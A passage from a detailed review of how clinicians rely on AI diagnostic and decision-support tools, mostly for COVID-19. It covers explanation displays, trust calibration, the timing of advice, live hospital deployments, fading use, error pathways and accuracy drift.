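These results are compatible because a clinician can trust a program more in general and still rely on it less in a particular case. Suppose a scan has three hazy patches and the heatmap highlights only one. The radiologist can see that the program responds to diseased lung, and may reasonably think better of it than of a program that gives only a label. But the radiologist can also see that it apparently overlooked two patches in this patient, and may ignore an answer they would have accepted without the heatmap.

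Lower reliance is an improvement only if the diagnoses clinicians reject are mostly wrong, and an incomplete heatmap doesn't reliably show which ones are. Networks are trained to produce the correct label, not to find every patch of abnormal lung, and one typical patch may be enough for a correct diagnosis. A radiologist who rejects diagnoses because their heatmaps are incomplete will therefore reject some correct ones. More complete heatmaps would remove this reason for doubt, but they might also make clinicians more likely to accept wrong diagnoses.

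Clinicians can also place more trust in a tool that leads them to less accurate decisions, so staff trust can be a poor guide for a hospital choosing between tools. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study of a different infection, found that clinicians made more accurate decisions with explained AI support than with the Centor score, a short checklist of symptoms and signs. Their average trust rating was nonetheless higher for the checklist (4.95) than for the AI support when it showed feature contributions (4.62) or the program's performance figures (4.65).

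### Survival estimates for critically ill patients

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern in a triage experiment that concerned prognosis, not diagnosis. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 32 anaesthetists and intensive care physicians in Vienna each reviewed the records of 59 critically ill patients within a four-hour limit. For each patient, they estimated the probability of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, gave a second estimate and decided whether to admit the patient.

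The researchers told the physicians that two AI systems were available, one of which explained its estimates. Both displayed the same predetermined number, based on a published COVID-19 mortality score. The explanation was a chart of supposedly influential factors, some of them fictional, with values the researchers had generated at random.

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
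| Median weight of advice | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Median trust, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 4 |

The difference in weight of advice could easily be due to chance (P = 0.115), while the difference in trust was significant. But the physicians rated their trust in February 2023, at least eight months after taking part, and only those who remembered the systems could answer. They may have been rating the general idea of a system with explanations more than their experience of the one they used. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect on reliance, since the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.2.

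In 30% of cases the physicians did not change their estimate at all, and in the others they typically moved about halfway to the computer's figure. The median weight does not show this split. The physicians did not follow the advice more as the hours passed, although the researchers had designed the task to tire them.

Laxar and colleagues suggest that some physicians became sceptical because they doubted certain factors in the explanation. Their doubt was justified, because the chart was partly invented. An explanation with no real information about the patient should not change anyone's decision, so the stable weight of advice is reassuring. The higher trust is less reassuring, because the uninformative explanation apparently caused it.

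### A risk tool for patients with cancer and COVID-19

The CORONET experiment also involved prognosis, but its explanations were genuine. Wysocki and colleagues showed their 23 participants five cases with only a score and a recommendation, then five more that also had two charts. One chart showed the SHAP bars. The other showed the patient among all the patients used to build the model, with each patient's score and actual outcome, so participants could see that some people with low scores had died.

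Before using CORONET, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. The tool did not report its uncertainty. The charts were easy to read but did not significantly change participants' satisfaction, trust or understanding of the model. The tool may have seemed more helpful in cases where participants were unsure (P = 0.056).

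The paper says explanations reduced automation bias, and fewer participants followed the wrong recommendation that came with an explanation than the one that came without. However, the two recommendations were for different patients, and every participant saw the explained cases second. The bars also could not show the actual mistake. They show only what the model used, and CORONET does not account for the dangers of cancer treatment, so participants had to notice that these were missing.

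In Orlowska's thesis on advice about whether to admit COVID-19 patients, clinicians complied with 86% of the recommendations that came with explanations, although only half of the predictions were correct. The explanations therefore did not prevent over-reliance, but they may not have caused it, because clinicians might have complied just as often without them.

These experiments are imperfect evidence about diagnosis. A physician cannot check a survival estimate against anything in the patient's record, but a radiologist can look at the highlighted part of a scan and judge whether it is diseased. Explanations might therefore help more with images. Heatmaps from COVID-19 X-ray programs still have the same gap as CORONET's charts, because a heatmap does not show the doctor that the program has no information about the patient's infected husband.

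### Which explanation works best with X-rays

Experiments with chest X-rays are closer to COVID-19 diagnosis, although those described here tested other findings. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave physicians AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. The 220 participants included 132 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. A local explanation pointed to a particular area of the X-ray, while a global one gave more general reasoning and similar images from earlier examinations.

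The type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and trust, even when they were unaware of the effect. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Paul Yi, one of the researchers, warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer and urged developers to consider how each form of explanation might affect reliance. If physicians do not notice such effects, their preferences are a poor guide to which explanation is safe.

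Hospitals can learn only a limited amount from *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 39 nurses and physicians to compare feature contributions, counterfactuals and rules as explanations for a network that predicts which ward patients will die or need intensive care within a day. In one example, the counterfactual was that the patient would not have been in the top 5% of risk if they had had a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less added oxygen and higher blood pressure. The rule listed four conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that together would probably keep the patient in the top 5% whatever the other results.

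All three types of explanation increased participants' stated trust and understanding, and feature contributions had the strongest effects. Nearly half of the participants wanted to see several types together. But the model classified all five cases as high-risk, and an expert had checked that clinicians would agree. Because the cases included no false alarms, the study measured how persuasive each explanation was, but not whether it helped participants reject bad advice.

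Written explanations seem particularly persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays with explanations given as heatmaps, text or both, and varied whether the advice and the explanations were correct. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heatmap reduced it. This may be because fluent text can sound right without offering anything to check, and a heatmap adds a highlighted area that the reader can compare with the X-ray.

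The format of the text also affects how well clinicians judge advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that, in a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists using a large language model were most accurate when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day.

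In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to make a program's advice easier to check by showing physicians four confirmed examples of the diagnosis it suggested. Each of the 69 physicians diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, some with these examples, some with a heatmap, some with only the program's answer and some without help. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the program was wrong on a third of them.

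| Physicians saw | Accuracy when the program was right | Accuracy when the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program's answer and example images | 69% | 27% |
| Program's answer and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Program's answer only | 64% | 27% |
| No advice | 45% | 24% |

The paper favours the example images, but their five-point advantage over the plain answer is smaller than the margin of error. No display helped when the program was wrong. Physicians were just as inaccurate on those X-rays without advice, so the images were probably hard to read, and the low accuracy is not evidence that wrong advice misled anyone. For those X-rays, the example method also showed four clear pictures of the wrong disease. Examples of the most likely alternative might have made the mistake easier to spot, but the study did not test this.

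In a study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, explanations had a similarly small effect on ten sonographers estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the program's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation cut it to 14.3 days, but this further gain was not significant, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation than without it.

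*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five, made no clear difference in three and had mixed effects in two. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten. In one of the studies, Naiseh and colleagues found that 41 medical practitioners accepted chemotherapy recommendations more readily with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. This may be because busy clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or used them to confirm what they already thought, as Naiseh's team had found in earlier interviews.

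### Showing how dependable the tool is

A tool can show the clinician how likely it is to be wrong instead of giving reasons for its advice. The aim is to match the clinician's trust to the tool's actual reliability, which researchers call trust calibration.

Clinicians may not use a program's confidence score to judge its advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 study of skin cancer, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the program's decisions by 17.5%. The program also displayed its confidence, but the average trust rating was almost the same for high-confidence predictions (6.95) as for low-confidence ones (6.96). Agreement made a much larger difference, with an average rating of 7.55 when the program's diagnosis matched the clinician's and 4.8 when it did not. Ratings like these mostly measure whether the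 tool agreed with the clinician, so they are of little help when the two disagree.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) examined ways to present a program's uncertainty, also for skin cancer. Participants were right in 53% of cases before they saw the program's prediction and 67% afterwards, still below the program's own accuracy. Their accuracy rose on every case the program got right and fell on every case it got wrong. The advice helped overall because the program was usually right, but participants did not spot its mistakes.

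Another approach is to ask clinicians to think about the tool's reliability. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from a program that takes patients' medical histories. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list included it.

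Answering this question did not make physicians more accurate. Those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who did not. The study was small, but its confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 4 percentage points, far below the 15 points the researchers considered important.

This was because the physicians could not reliably tell whether a list contained the correct diagnosis. They said "yes" for 87% of the lists that contained it and for 64% of those that did not. Overall they were right 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The exercise asked them to judge the lists' reliability but gave them no evidence to base that judgement on. Sakamoto and colleagues report that physicians diagnosed much more accurately when they had judged the list correctly (54.5% against 20.8%), but this does not show that better calibration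 leads to better diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily tell whether it is on the list.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment that compared five ways of telling 272 participants about an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy, which the researchers describe as the most common approach in practice, did not improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was wrong but confident, although they did not report understanding the system any better.

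This information could be valuable for the COVID-19 programs. Xception, for example, was much less accurate for current smokers in Leeds than for patients there overall. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would have badly overestimated the program's accuracy for a smoker, and no heatmap would have corrected this. CORONET partly provided such information with a chart of earlier patients and their outcomes, but Wysocki and colleagues did not test the chart's effect separately.

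To use this method for COVID-19, a hospital needs enough earlier patients with reliable diagnoses. If a tool was right about 6 of 10 similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. Two patients with similar X-rays may differ in how long they have been ill, which strongly affects whether an X-ray can reveal the infection. The method has the best experimental support of the displays described here, but nobody has shown that it helps doctors diagnose COVID-19.

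### Advice before or after the clinician's answer

A hospital can also choose whether to show the advice before or after clinicians make their own diagnosis. Clinicians who see the advice first may anchor on it, using it as the starting point for their own judgement, while those who diagnose first may be unwilling to reconsider.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the program's results together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the results and could then revise them. The majority opinion of at least ten experts served as the correct answer. The accuracy figures in the table cover only findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree.

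| | Advice with the image | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the program that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the program was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the program was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the program's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with the program. They resisted wrong advice slightly better than radiologists who saw the advice first, but gained less from correct advice. These figures suggest that showing the advice first is better if the program is right in more than about two thirds of cases, and that showing it afterwards is better otherwise, but this threshold is very uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

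The timing of the advice made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined these more carefully regardless of the advice. Those who saw the advice at the start also asked for a colleague's opinion more often when they disagreed with it. For a suspected COVID-19 patient, the equivalent might be another swab, which is better than just choosing between the clinician's judgment and the program's.

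Giving an answer before seeing the advice did not take longer in this experiment, which addresses a common objection. Answering first also records what the clinician thought before the advice, which a hospital needs to know to calculate how often staff abandon correct answers. A hospital could reasonably show the advice after the clinician answers while a COVID-19 tool is new there, and show it earlier only if the tool proves accurate on the hospital's own patients.

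### Are explanations necessary for safe use?

Many researchers treat explanations as a condition for using AI in medicine. Goel and colleagues call explainability essential for diagnosis and consider the reason for a decision as important as the decision. Laxar and colleagues cite the Barcelona Declaration, a statement on AI development in Europe, which calls for systems to explain their decisions in language their users understand.

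The case for explanations is strongest when developers are the users. *COVIDNet-CT* (2020), which presented a network for detecting COVID-19 on CT scans, used an explanation method to examine early models and found that some based their decisions on the patient table and on imaging artefacts. Measuring accuracy on scans from the same sources could not have revealed this. Developers have time to study many images, can check a suspicion by editing an image or testing at another hospital, and can retrain the network before it affects any patient, as the work on X-ray shortcuts also showed.

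Even for developers, a convincing heatmap is weak evidence that a network is sound. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* notes that some heatmaps look much the same whether the network is trained or its filters still contain random numbers. Such a heatmap reflects the image more than what the network has learned. Developers can make this comparison with their own heatmap method before relying on it.

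A clinician at the bedside has a few minutes to judge advice about one patient and cannot edit the image or retrain the network. In the experiments described here, explanations sometimes raised trust and sometimes changed accuracy, but they did not reliably help clinicians recognise wrong advice, and text-only explanations made over-reliance worse. Doctors use rapid antigen tests safely without an explanation of each result because they know roughly how often the tests are wrong and can order an RT-PCR test when a result seems doubtful. An explanation does not replace knowing the error rate, which is harder to obtain for software whose accuracy varies with the hospital and the patient.

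A heatmap can still give a doctor good reason to disregard an individual result if it highlights a side marker or the scanner table. But the doctor learns very little from a heatmap that highlights the lungs, because the program may have mistaken another pneumonia for COVID-19.

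## What happened in live hospital use

Participants in a reader study look at the tool's advice because the researchers ask them to, but doctors in a hospital can ignore a score or never open it. A hospital tool also has to work on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet. A few teams installed chest X-ray software in working hospitals and measured its accuracy or asked doctors about it. They recorded much less about what doctors did with the results.

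### A chest X-ray score in 12 Minnesota hospitals

The most detailed live study of a COVID-19 tool was done at M Health Fairview, a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial*, trained a convolutional network on 2,220 of the group's X-rays from infected patients and 36,288 from before the pandemic, plus some public images. The program outlined the lungs before analysing them, which was meant to make it less likely to rely on image features unrelated to the disease. It also set aside unusable images, about 10% of the total, for a person to check.

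From 10 November 2020, the hospitals' electronic record system, made by Epic, fetched new chest X-rays, ran the program and stored a score from 0 to 1 in the patient's record. The score was "for investigational purposes", and the team ran an eight-week campaign to teach staff about it. The study covered adults in emergency departments and on wards who had tested negative or had no result yet.

| Test | X-rays | Infected | AUC |
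|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Not listed | Not listed | Above 0.95 |
| Same hospital group, July 2020 | 7,005 | 25% | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 10,002 | 30% | 0.76 |
| Emory University | 2,002 | 50% | 0.72 |
| Live, 11–16 November 2020 | 683 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Live, 1 January–18 March 2021 | 5,335 | 4.8% | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues call the result on public collections unrealistic. Morton (2022), in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, reports that the final version of the paper gives lower AUCs, 0.72 for Indiana and 0.66 for Emory. The tests at outside hospitals therefore predicted the live result better than the test on the group's own patients did.

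The choice of patients probably explains part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.70. The July test used all adult X-rays, presumably including those of patients already in hospital with a COVID-19 diagnosis. The live study left out anyone known to be infected, so it probably had more patients early in the illness, when DeepCOVID-XR also missed more infections. Sun and colleagues accept that their program might have scored better on patients with a known infection, but those patients do not need a diagnosis.

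The reference standard may have lowered the live result too. The researchers counted a patient as infected if a PCR test was positive within four weeks of the X-ray. Someone who caught the virus two weeks after a clear X-ray would count as a missed case.

The paper's precision and recall figures, which are 97% and 45% for January to March 2021, probably describe negative results. If they described positive results, the program would have raised only about four false alarms on more than 5,000 X-rays from uninfected patients, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.70. Precision also rose from 95% to 98% as infections became rarer, whereas the precision of positive results normally falls. If the figures do describe negative results, the program cleared only 45% of uninfected patients, and about 3% of those it cleared were infected, compared with 4.8% of all the patients, so a doctor would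 learn very little from a negative result.

Accuracy showed no clear change over the 19 weeks. The researchers divided the period from January to March into four parts, and the AUCs were 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. The last AUC was based on only about 47 infections and had a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.83, so the study could have missed a moderate rise or fall. The study also ended before the Delta and Omicron waves.

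### Results by severity, sex and ethnicity

The program gave higher scores to sicker patients. The median score was 0.2 for infected patients who needed intensive care, 0.1 for other infected patients and 0.0 for uninfected ones. The groups' scores overlapped heavily, and at least a quarter of the infected patients who needed intensive care had scores that round to zero.

| Group | AUC at Emory | AUC in live use (95% interval) |
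|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.75 | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) |
| Women | 0.69 | 0.66 (0.61–0.71) |
| White patients | 0.68 | 0.65 (0.61–0.69) |
| Black patients | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.62–0.81) |
| Asian patients | Included in "other" | 0.94 (0.86–1.0) |
| Other patients | 0.78 | 0.82 (0.71–0.93) |

The high figure for Asian patients comes from only about 19 infections. The AUC was 0.06 lower for women than for men, both at Emory and in live use, although Sun and colleagues conclude that the program performed equitably and describe its accuracy as similar for men and women in their abstract. The British study of ten designs showed the same tendency. Sun and colleagues, like the British researchers, suggest that differences in severity explain the gap, but the tool would still protect women less.

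Sun and colleagues conclude that such a tool can support a clinical diagnosis but not replace it, because the diagnosis depends largely on exposure, signs and symptoms. They compare the score to a white blood cell count in suspected appendicitis, which has an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 and which doctors still find useful. A weak test can help when combined with other evidence, but a blood count gives a surgeon information that an examination cannot. Most doctors who see the COVID-19 score, by contrast, can also look at the X-ray. In a separate comparison that Morton reports, two radiologists were right in 67.8% and 68.6% of cases and the program in 63.5%. To show that the score adds something, researchers would have to compare diagnoses made with and without it.

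The live study measured the program's accuracy, but not whether doctors opened the score, ordered a swab because of it or moved a patient.

### Emergency physicians in San Diego

Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, asked doctors directly about their decisions. On 25 March 2020, UC San Diego Health made a pneumonia detector available in its two emergency departments. The developers had trained it on X-rays from before the pandemic, so it detected pneumonia in general rather than COVID-19 specifically. About four minutes after each X-ray, the detector added a colour-coded copy of the image showing the probability of pneumonia at each point.

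Between 8 April and 9 May, research assistants working remotely contacted physicians during their shifts and asked three short questions about a particular X-ray. They collected 202 answers from 45 physicians, covering about a tenth of the X-rays the software analysed. In 178 answers, physicians agreed that the tool was easy to use, and in 41 (20%) they said it had contributed to their decision. The paper presents this as 20% of physicians, but many answered more than once, so the number who ever said yes could be much smaller than 41.

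Physicians could name more than one effect. Twelve of the 41 answers mentioned treatment, 11 mentioned tests, 11 the length of the patient's stay in the department and 6 the final diagnosis. Four, or 2% of all answers, concerned whether to admit the patient. Several physicians said that they had ordered a PCR test because of the software and that the patient had turned out to be infected. This may be the software's most valuable use, but the researchers did not count these cases or the tests that came back negative.

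Self-reports are weak evidence of what the software changed. Doctors were asked whether it had "contributed" to their decision, and a doctor can answer yes even when it only confirmed an existing plan. Doctors also cannot know for certain what they would have done without it. Nobody recorded what they had planned before seeing the software's result, or checked whether the decisions it influenced were better.

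Who chose to answer may also have affected the results. Carlile and colleagues note that physicians could decline and that enthusiasts or critics may have been more willing to answer. Trainees said yes in 26% of their answers and senior physicians in 17%, which fits the larger gains that many experiments found for less experienced readers. But each person could answer several times, so a few enthusiastic trainees could have produced the difference.

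### Everyday use in South Korea and Germany

Doctors in San Diego had used their software for only a few weeks when they answered questions about it. At Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, a commercial program from the company Lunit had analysed every adult's chest X-ray since the hospital opened in March 2020, on average about 6,800 a month. It was a general detector that at first detected lung nodules, consolidation and collapsed lungs, and later nine kinds of finding. Doctors saw a score in their list of X-rays and could scroll down from the original image to see what the program had marked.

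For *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (2023), Shin, Lee and colleagues sent all 194 doctors a questionnaire in July 2021. Of the 123 who replied, 91 finished it, including 13 radiologists. The table gives the average of the doctors' own estimates.

| Estimate | Clinicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the day's chest X-rays for which they consulted the software | 45.9% | 82.5% |
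| How far they changed their own readings after seeing its results, from 0 to 100% | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| Trust in its results, from 0 to 100% | 64.9% | 66.5% |

The abstract presents some of these averages as shares of doctors. For instance, it states that 21% of clinicians changed their readings, but the survey did not measure that share. The averages also hide large differences between clinicians. At least a quarter consulted the software for 7% of their X-rays or fewer, and at least another quarter consulted it every time. Both groups worked in the same hospital and had the software on the same screens.

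Three quarters of the doctors said they looked at the results to avoid missing something, and 28% said looking at them had become routine. Routine keeps a tool in use, but doctors who open the results out of habit may not check them carefully. Only 13% of the doctors, none of them radiologists, named telling one disease from another as a main advantage. The doctors valued the software mainly for pointing out abnormal areas, but a COVID-19 tool also has to identify their cause.

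Doctors believed the software had made their readings faster and more accurate, but Shin and colleagues did not compare these beliefs with the actual readings. About a third of the hospital's doctors did not reply, and they may have used the software less.

The German report *Routine Usage of AI-based Chest X-ray Reading Support* (Ridder, Preuhs and colleagues, 2022) describes a Siemens program at ten smaller hospitals and practices that share a radiology service. In one month the program analysed about 1,400 X-rays for five kinds of finding, none specific to COVID-19. It flagged 22% to 53% of images, depending on the site. The local radiologists thought this range realistic because some sites treated much sicker patients than others.

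The program's result matched the physician's opinion in eight out of ten cases. There was no reference standard, so it is unknown whether the program or the physician was right in the rest. If physicians saw the result before forming an opinion, some of the agreement could be due to the program's influence. In interviews, doctors most valued a second look at the image and help at night. Radiologists tended to prefer a program with reliable negative results, while other clinicians tended to prefer one with reliable positive results, so one threshold may not suit both groups.

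Ridder and colleagues claim a big benefit for patients but did not measure any. Two of the four authors worked for Siemens. Their report does show that the software could run at ten sites with different X-ray machines without slowing the work.

### Availability and use

Announcements made it easy to overestimate how widely hospitals used COVID-19 tools. The University of Minnesota's *Researchers develop algorithm to analyze chest X-rays for COVID-19* (2020), a press release dated 1 October, stated that all 12 hospitals already used the program. But Sun and colleagues date its integration into the record system to 10 November, and then only for research. The release also offered the program free to more than 450 health systems that used Epic's software, and an Epic developer said that they could install it in as little as ten days. The release did not say how many other systems had installed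 it.

Hospitals would still have had to prepare the software for use after installing it. The program's entry in a catalogue run by the Radiological Society of North America, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* (2026), recommends that each institution set its own threshold, which requires data from local patients with known diagnoses. The entry also lists the model as available to researchers on request but not to the public.

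Hospitals used several companies' products in different ways. In Scotland, Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues tested a program called CovIx on emergency patients with COVID-19 symptoms and measured an AUC of 0.86 (*Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model*, 2021). Some of the researchers worked for CovIx's developer, Bering. In Italy, hospital doctors and staff of the company AITEM developed a tool to decide which emergency X-rays to read first (Tricarico, Calandri and colleagues, *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Automatic Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, 2022).

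| Company | Purpose of the software | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Lunit | General chest X-ray findings | All adult chest X-rays at one Korean hospital for at least 16 months |
| Siemens | General chest X-ray findings | About 1,400 X-rays in one month at ten German sites |
| Bering | COVID-19 and other pneumonia | Prospective accuracy test on 3,289 X-rays at four Scottish sites |
| AITEM | COVID-19 pneumonia | Preliminary "real life" test in the Turin area |

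The two programs with documented everyday use were general detectors. One plausible reason is that hospitals can use them for every patient with a chest X-ray, whether or not COVID-19 is common. Sun and colleagues' program detected only COVID-19, and by the time they finished their study, they thought it was less urgently needed because of rapid PCR tests.

Researchers sometimes described evaluation as deployment. Gashi and colleagues called their Swiss CT study the first effort to deploy such an algorithm in a radiology department's routine practice during the surge, but their accuracy figures came from past scans they had selected. In *Lessons from the COVID-19 Pandemic on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2021), Giansanti, Rossi and Monoscalco wrote that artificial intelligence in radiology often seemed confined to research. Their impression was not based on a count of hospitals,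 but it fits the examples here.

### Use that fades

Doctors may also stop using a tool that works well. The best figures on this come from outside COVID-19, in a 2026 trial of SHAKED, an emergency department decision support system built on several large language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The trial covered 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate.

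According to Yesil, use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Each additional hour on shift also reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. A doctor who opened it for half of the patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21% after four hours and 7% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That could explain why use fell during a shift, but not why it was lower in the fourth week than in the first, unless shifts had become longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients the system helped with. Late in a shift, doctors may also see fewer new patients and spend more time finishing earlier cases. They had not given up on the system altogether, since they were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, with odds about three times as high.

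A COVID-19 tool that doctors open only when they have time would protect patients unevenly. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on all X-rays, but that figure would overstate the tool's benefit because correct alerts that doctors never opened could not help them prevent infections.

### What clinicians say they want

Another study, not about COVID-19, suggests some reasons for low use. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Three quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for an emergency patient without a diagnosis, the kind of patient a COVID-19 tool is meant for.

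Ninety-one percent of respondents said that fitting in with their work was highly important when a hospital introduces such a tool, and 88% said the same of better results for patients. One nurse warned that people would avoid a tool "if you make it harder to use or make me click more". Among the 22 clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named poor training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust.

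Ten of the 11 people interviewed preferred an alert that let them choose whether to act on the advice over one that applied it unless they declined. Having that choice protects their judgement but also makes the tool easier to neglect. Darla and colleagues used invented alerts and cases, so they recorded what clinicians thought they would accept rather than what they would do late in a long shift. Their alert designs also differed in several ways at once, so having a choice may not fully explain the preference.

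CORAL, the rule-based system in Boston, avoided much of this problem because clinicians used it to end a patient's isolation. This gave them a practical reason to complete the form, whereas they have no such reason to check a score in a separate field of the record.

### Effects on patients

The live studies in Minnesota, San Diego, South Korea and Germany did not compare patient outcomes with and without the software. The Oxford blood-test pilot could not do so either, because the researchers hid the predictions from doctors. CORAL is the main exception among the COVID-19 systems described here. Patients left isolation sooner after its introduction, but faster laboratory tests may have contributed.

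Research on other uses of decision support shows that accurate advice does not always improve care. In the SHAKED trial, patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with the system and the unit without it, and consultations were not significantly faster with the system. A few months earlier, Technion UK (2026) had quoted a prediction that a system of the same name would soon shorten waiting times significantly.

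Other results are more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, cites a US study by Dean and colleagues of decision support for 6,848 patients with pneumonia. With the system, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after adjustment for other differences, and more patients went straight home. The review found mixed results overall and distinguishes systems built into clinical work from those that only send alerts.

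A pneumonia system can save lives by improving treatment, whereas a COVID-19 diagnostic tool would work mainly through earlier testing and isolation, so the size of the benefit in pneumonia does not show how large it would be in COVID-19. Evidence from emergency departments is also limited. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a September 2026 review, found that only eight of its 20 studies tested a tool in live or prospective use, and most were single-centre studies. Some of the eight reported faster treatment of heart attacks or more diagnoses of hepatitis C.

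The most useful outcomes to measure for a COVID-19 tool would be the time until a patient reaches the right ward and the number of patients who catch the virus in hospital. The Southampton researchers measured the first for bedside PCR during the first wave, so a hospital can collect such data even in an emergency.

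## Safety checks, approval and responsibility in hospitals

Infections caught in hospital are worth counting because false positives and false negatives can both cause them. A hospital can prevent some of these errors by testing a diagnostic tool before doctors see its results. The hospital also has to keep testing the tool, because its accuracy can fall later.

### How an error reaches a patient

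If the system gives an infected patient a low score and the doctor accepts it, the patient goes to an open ward and shares a bay, a bathroom and nurses with people admitted for other reasons. A swab on arrival limits the damage because staff can move the patient once the result comes back, which took about 21 hours with the laboratory test in Southampton. If the doctor does not order a swab because of the low score, the error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse or someone in the next bed falls ill.

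A false alarm can put an uninfected patient among infected ones. In the earlier example of a tool with 71% sensitivity and 92% specificity, 79% of flagged patients have COVID-19 when 30% of suspected patients do. An uninfected patient placed in a four-bed bay with three other flagged patients then has a 99% chance of sharing it with at least one infected person. When only 3% of suspected patients are infected, the chance is about 50%.

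An incorrect COVID-19 diagnosis can also lead doctors to miss the real illness. Breathlessness and a cloudy X-ray may come from heart failure, bacterial pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. Each needs different treatment, and a doctor who has accepted COVID-19 as the explanation has less reason to look for them.

### Why accuracy drifts

A tool's accuracy can change after installation even if nobody changes the software. This is called drift, and a pandemic causes it in several ways.

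| Change | Likely effect on a COVID-19 tool |
|---|---|
| Fewer patients are infected | A larger share of alarms are false |
| A new variant causes less pneumonia, as Omicron did | Image programs miss more infections |
| Vaccination makes the illness milder | Fewer infected patients have abnormal images or blood results |
| Influenza returns in winter | More uninfected patients resemble infected ones |
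| The laboratory adopts a more sensitive PCR method | Measured accuracy changes, because some patients get a different label |
| The hospital replaces its blood analysers or X-ray machines | Scores shift although the patients have not changed |

*Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) measured the combined effect of such changes at a hospital in Linz, Austria. The researchers trained six kinds of model to predict RT-PCR results from up to 100 routine blood measurements and the patient's age, sex and admission type. Their data covered 70,870 cases from 2019, all counted as uninfected, and 9,014 cases from 2020 with an RT-PCR test within 48 hours of the blood test. They tested the models in three ways.

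| Test patients | Infected | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection from 2019 and 2020 | 1.2% | 0.97 |
| Random selection from 2020 only | 8.2% | 0.92 |
| November and December 2020, after training on data up to October | 31.6% | 0.81 |

Only the last test resembles real use, in which a hospital trains a model on past patients and applies it to future ones. A hospital that relied on the first test would have expected an AUC of 0.97 but got 0.81.

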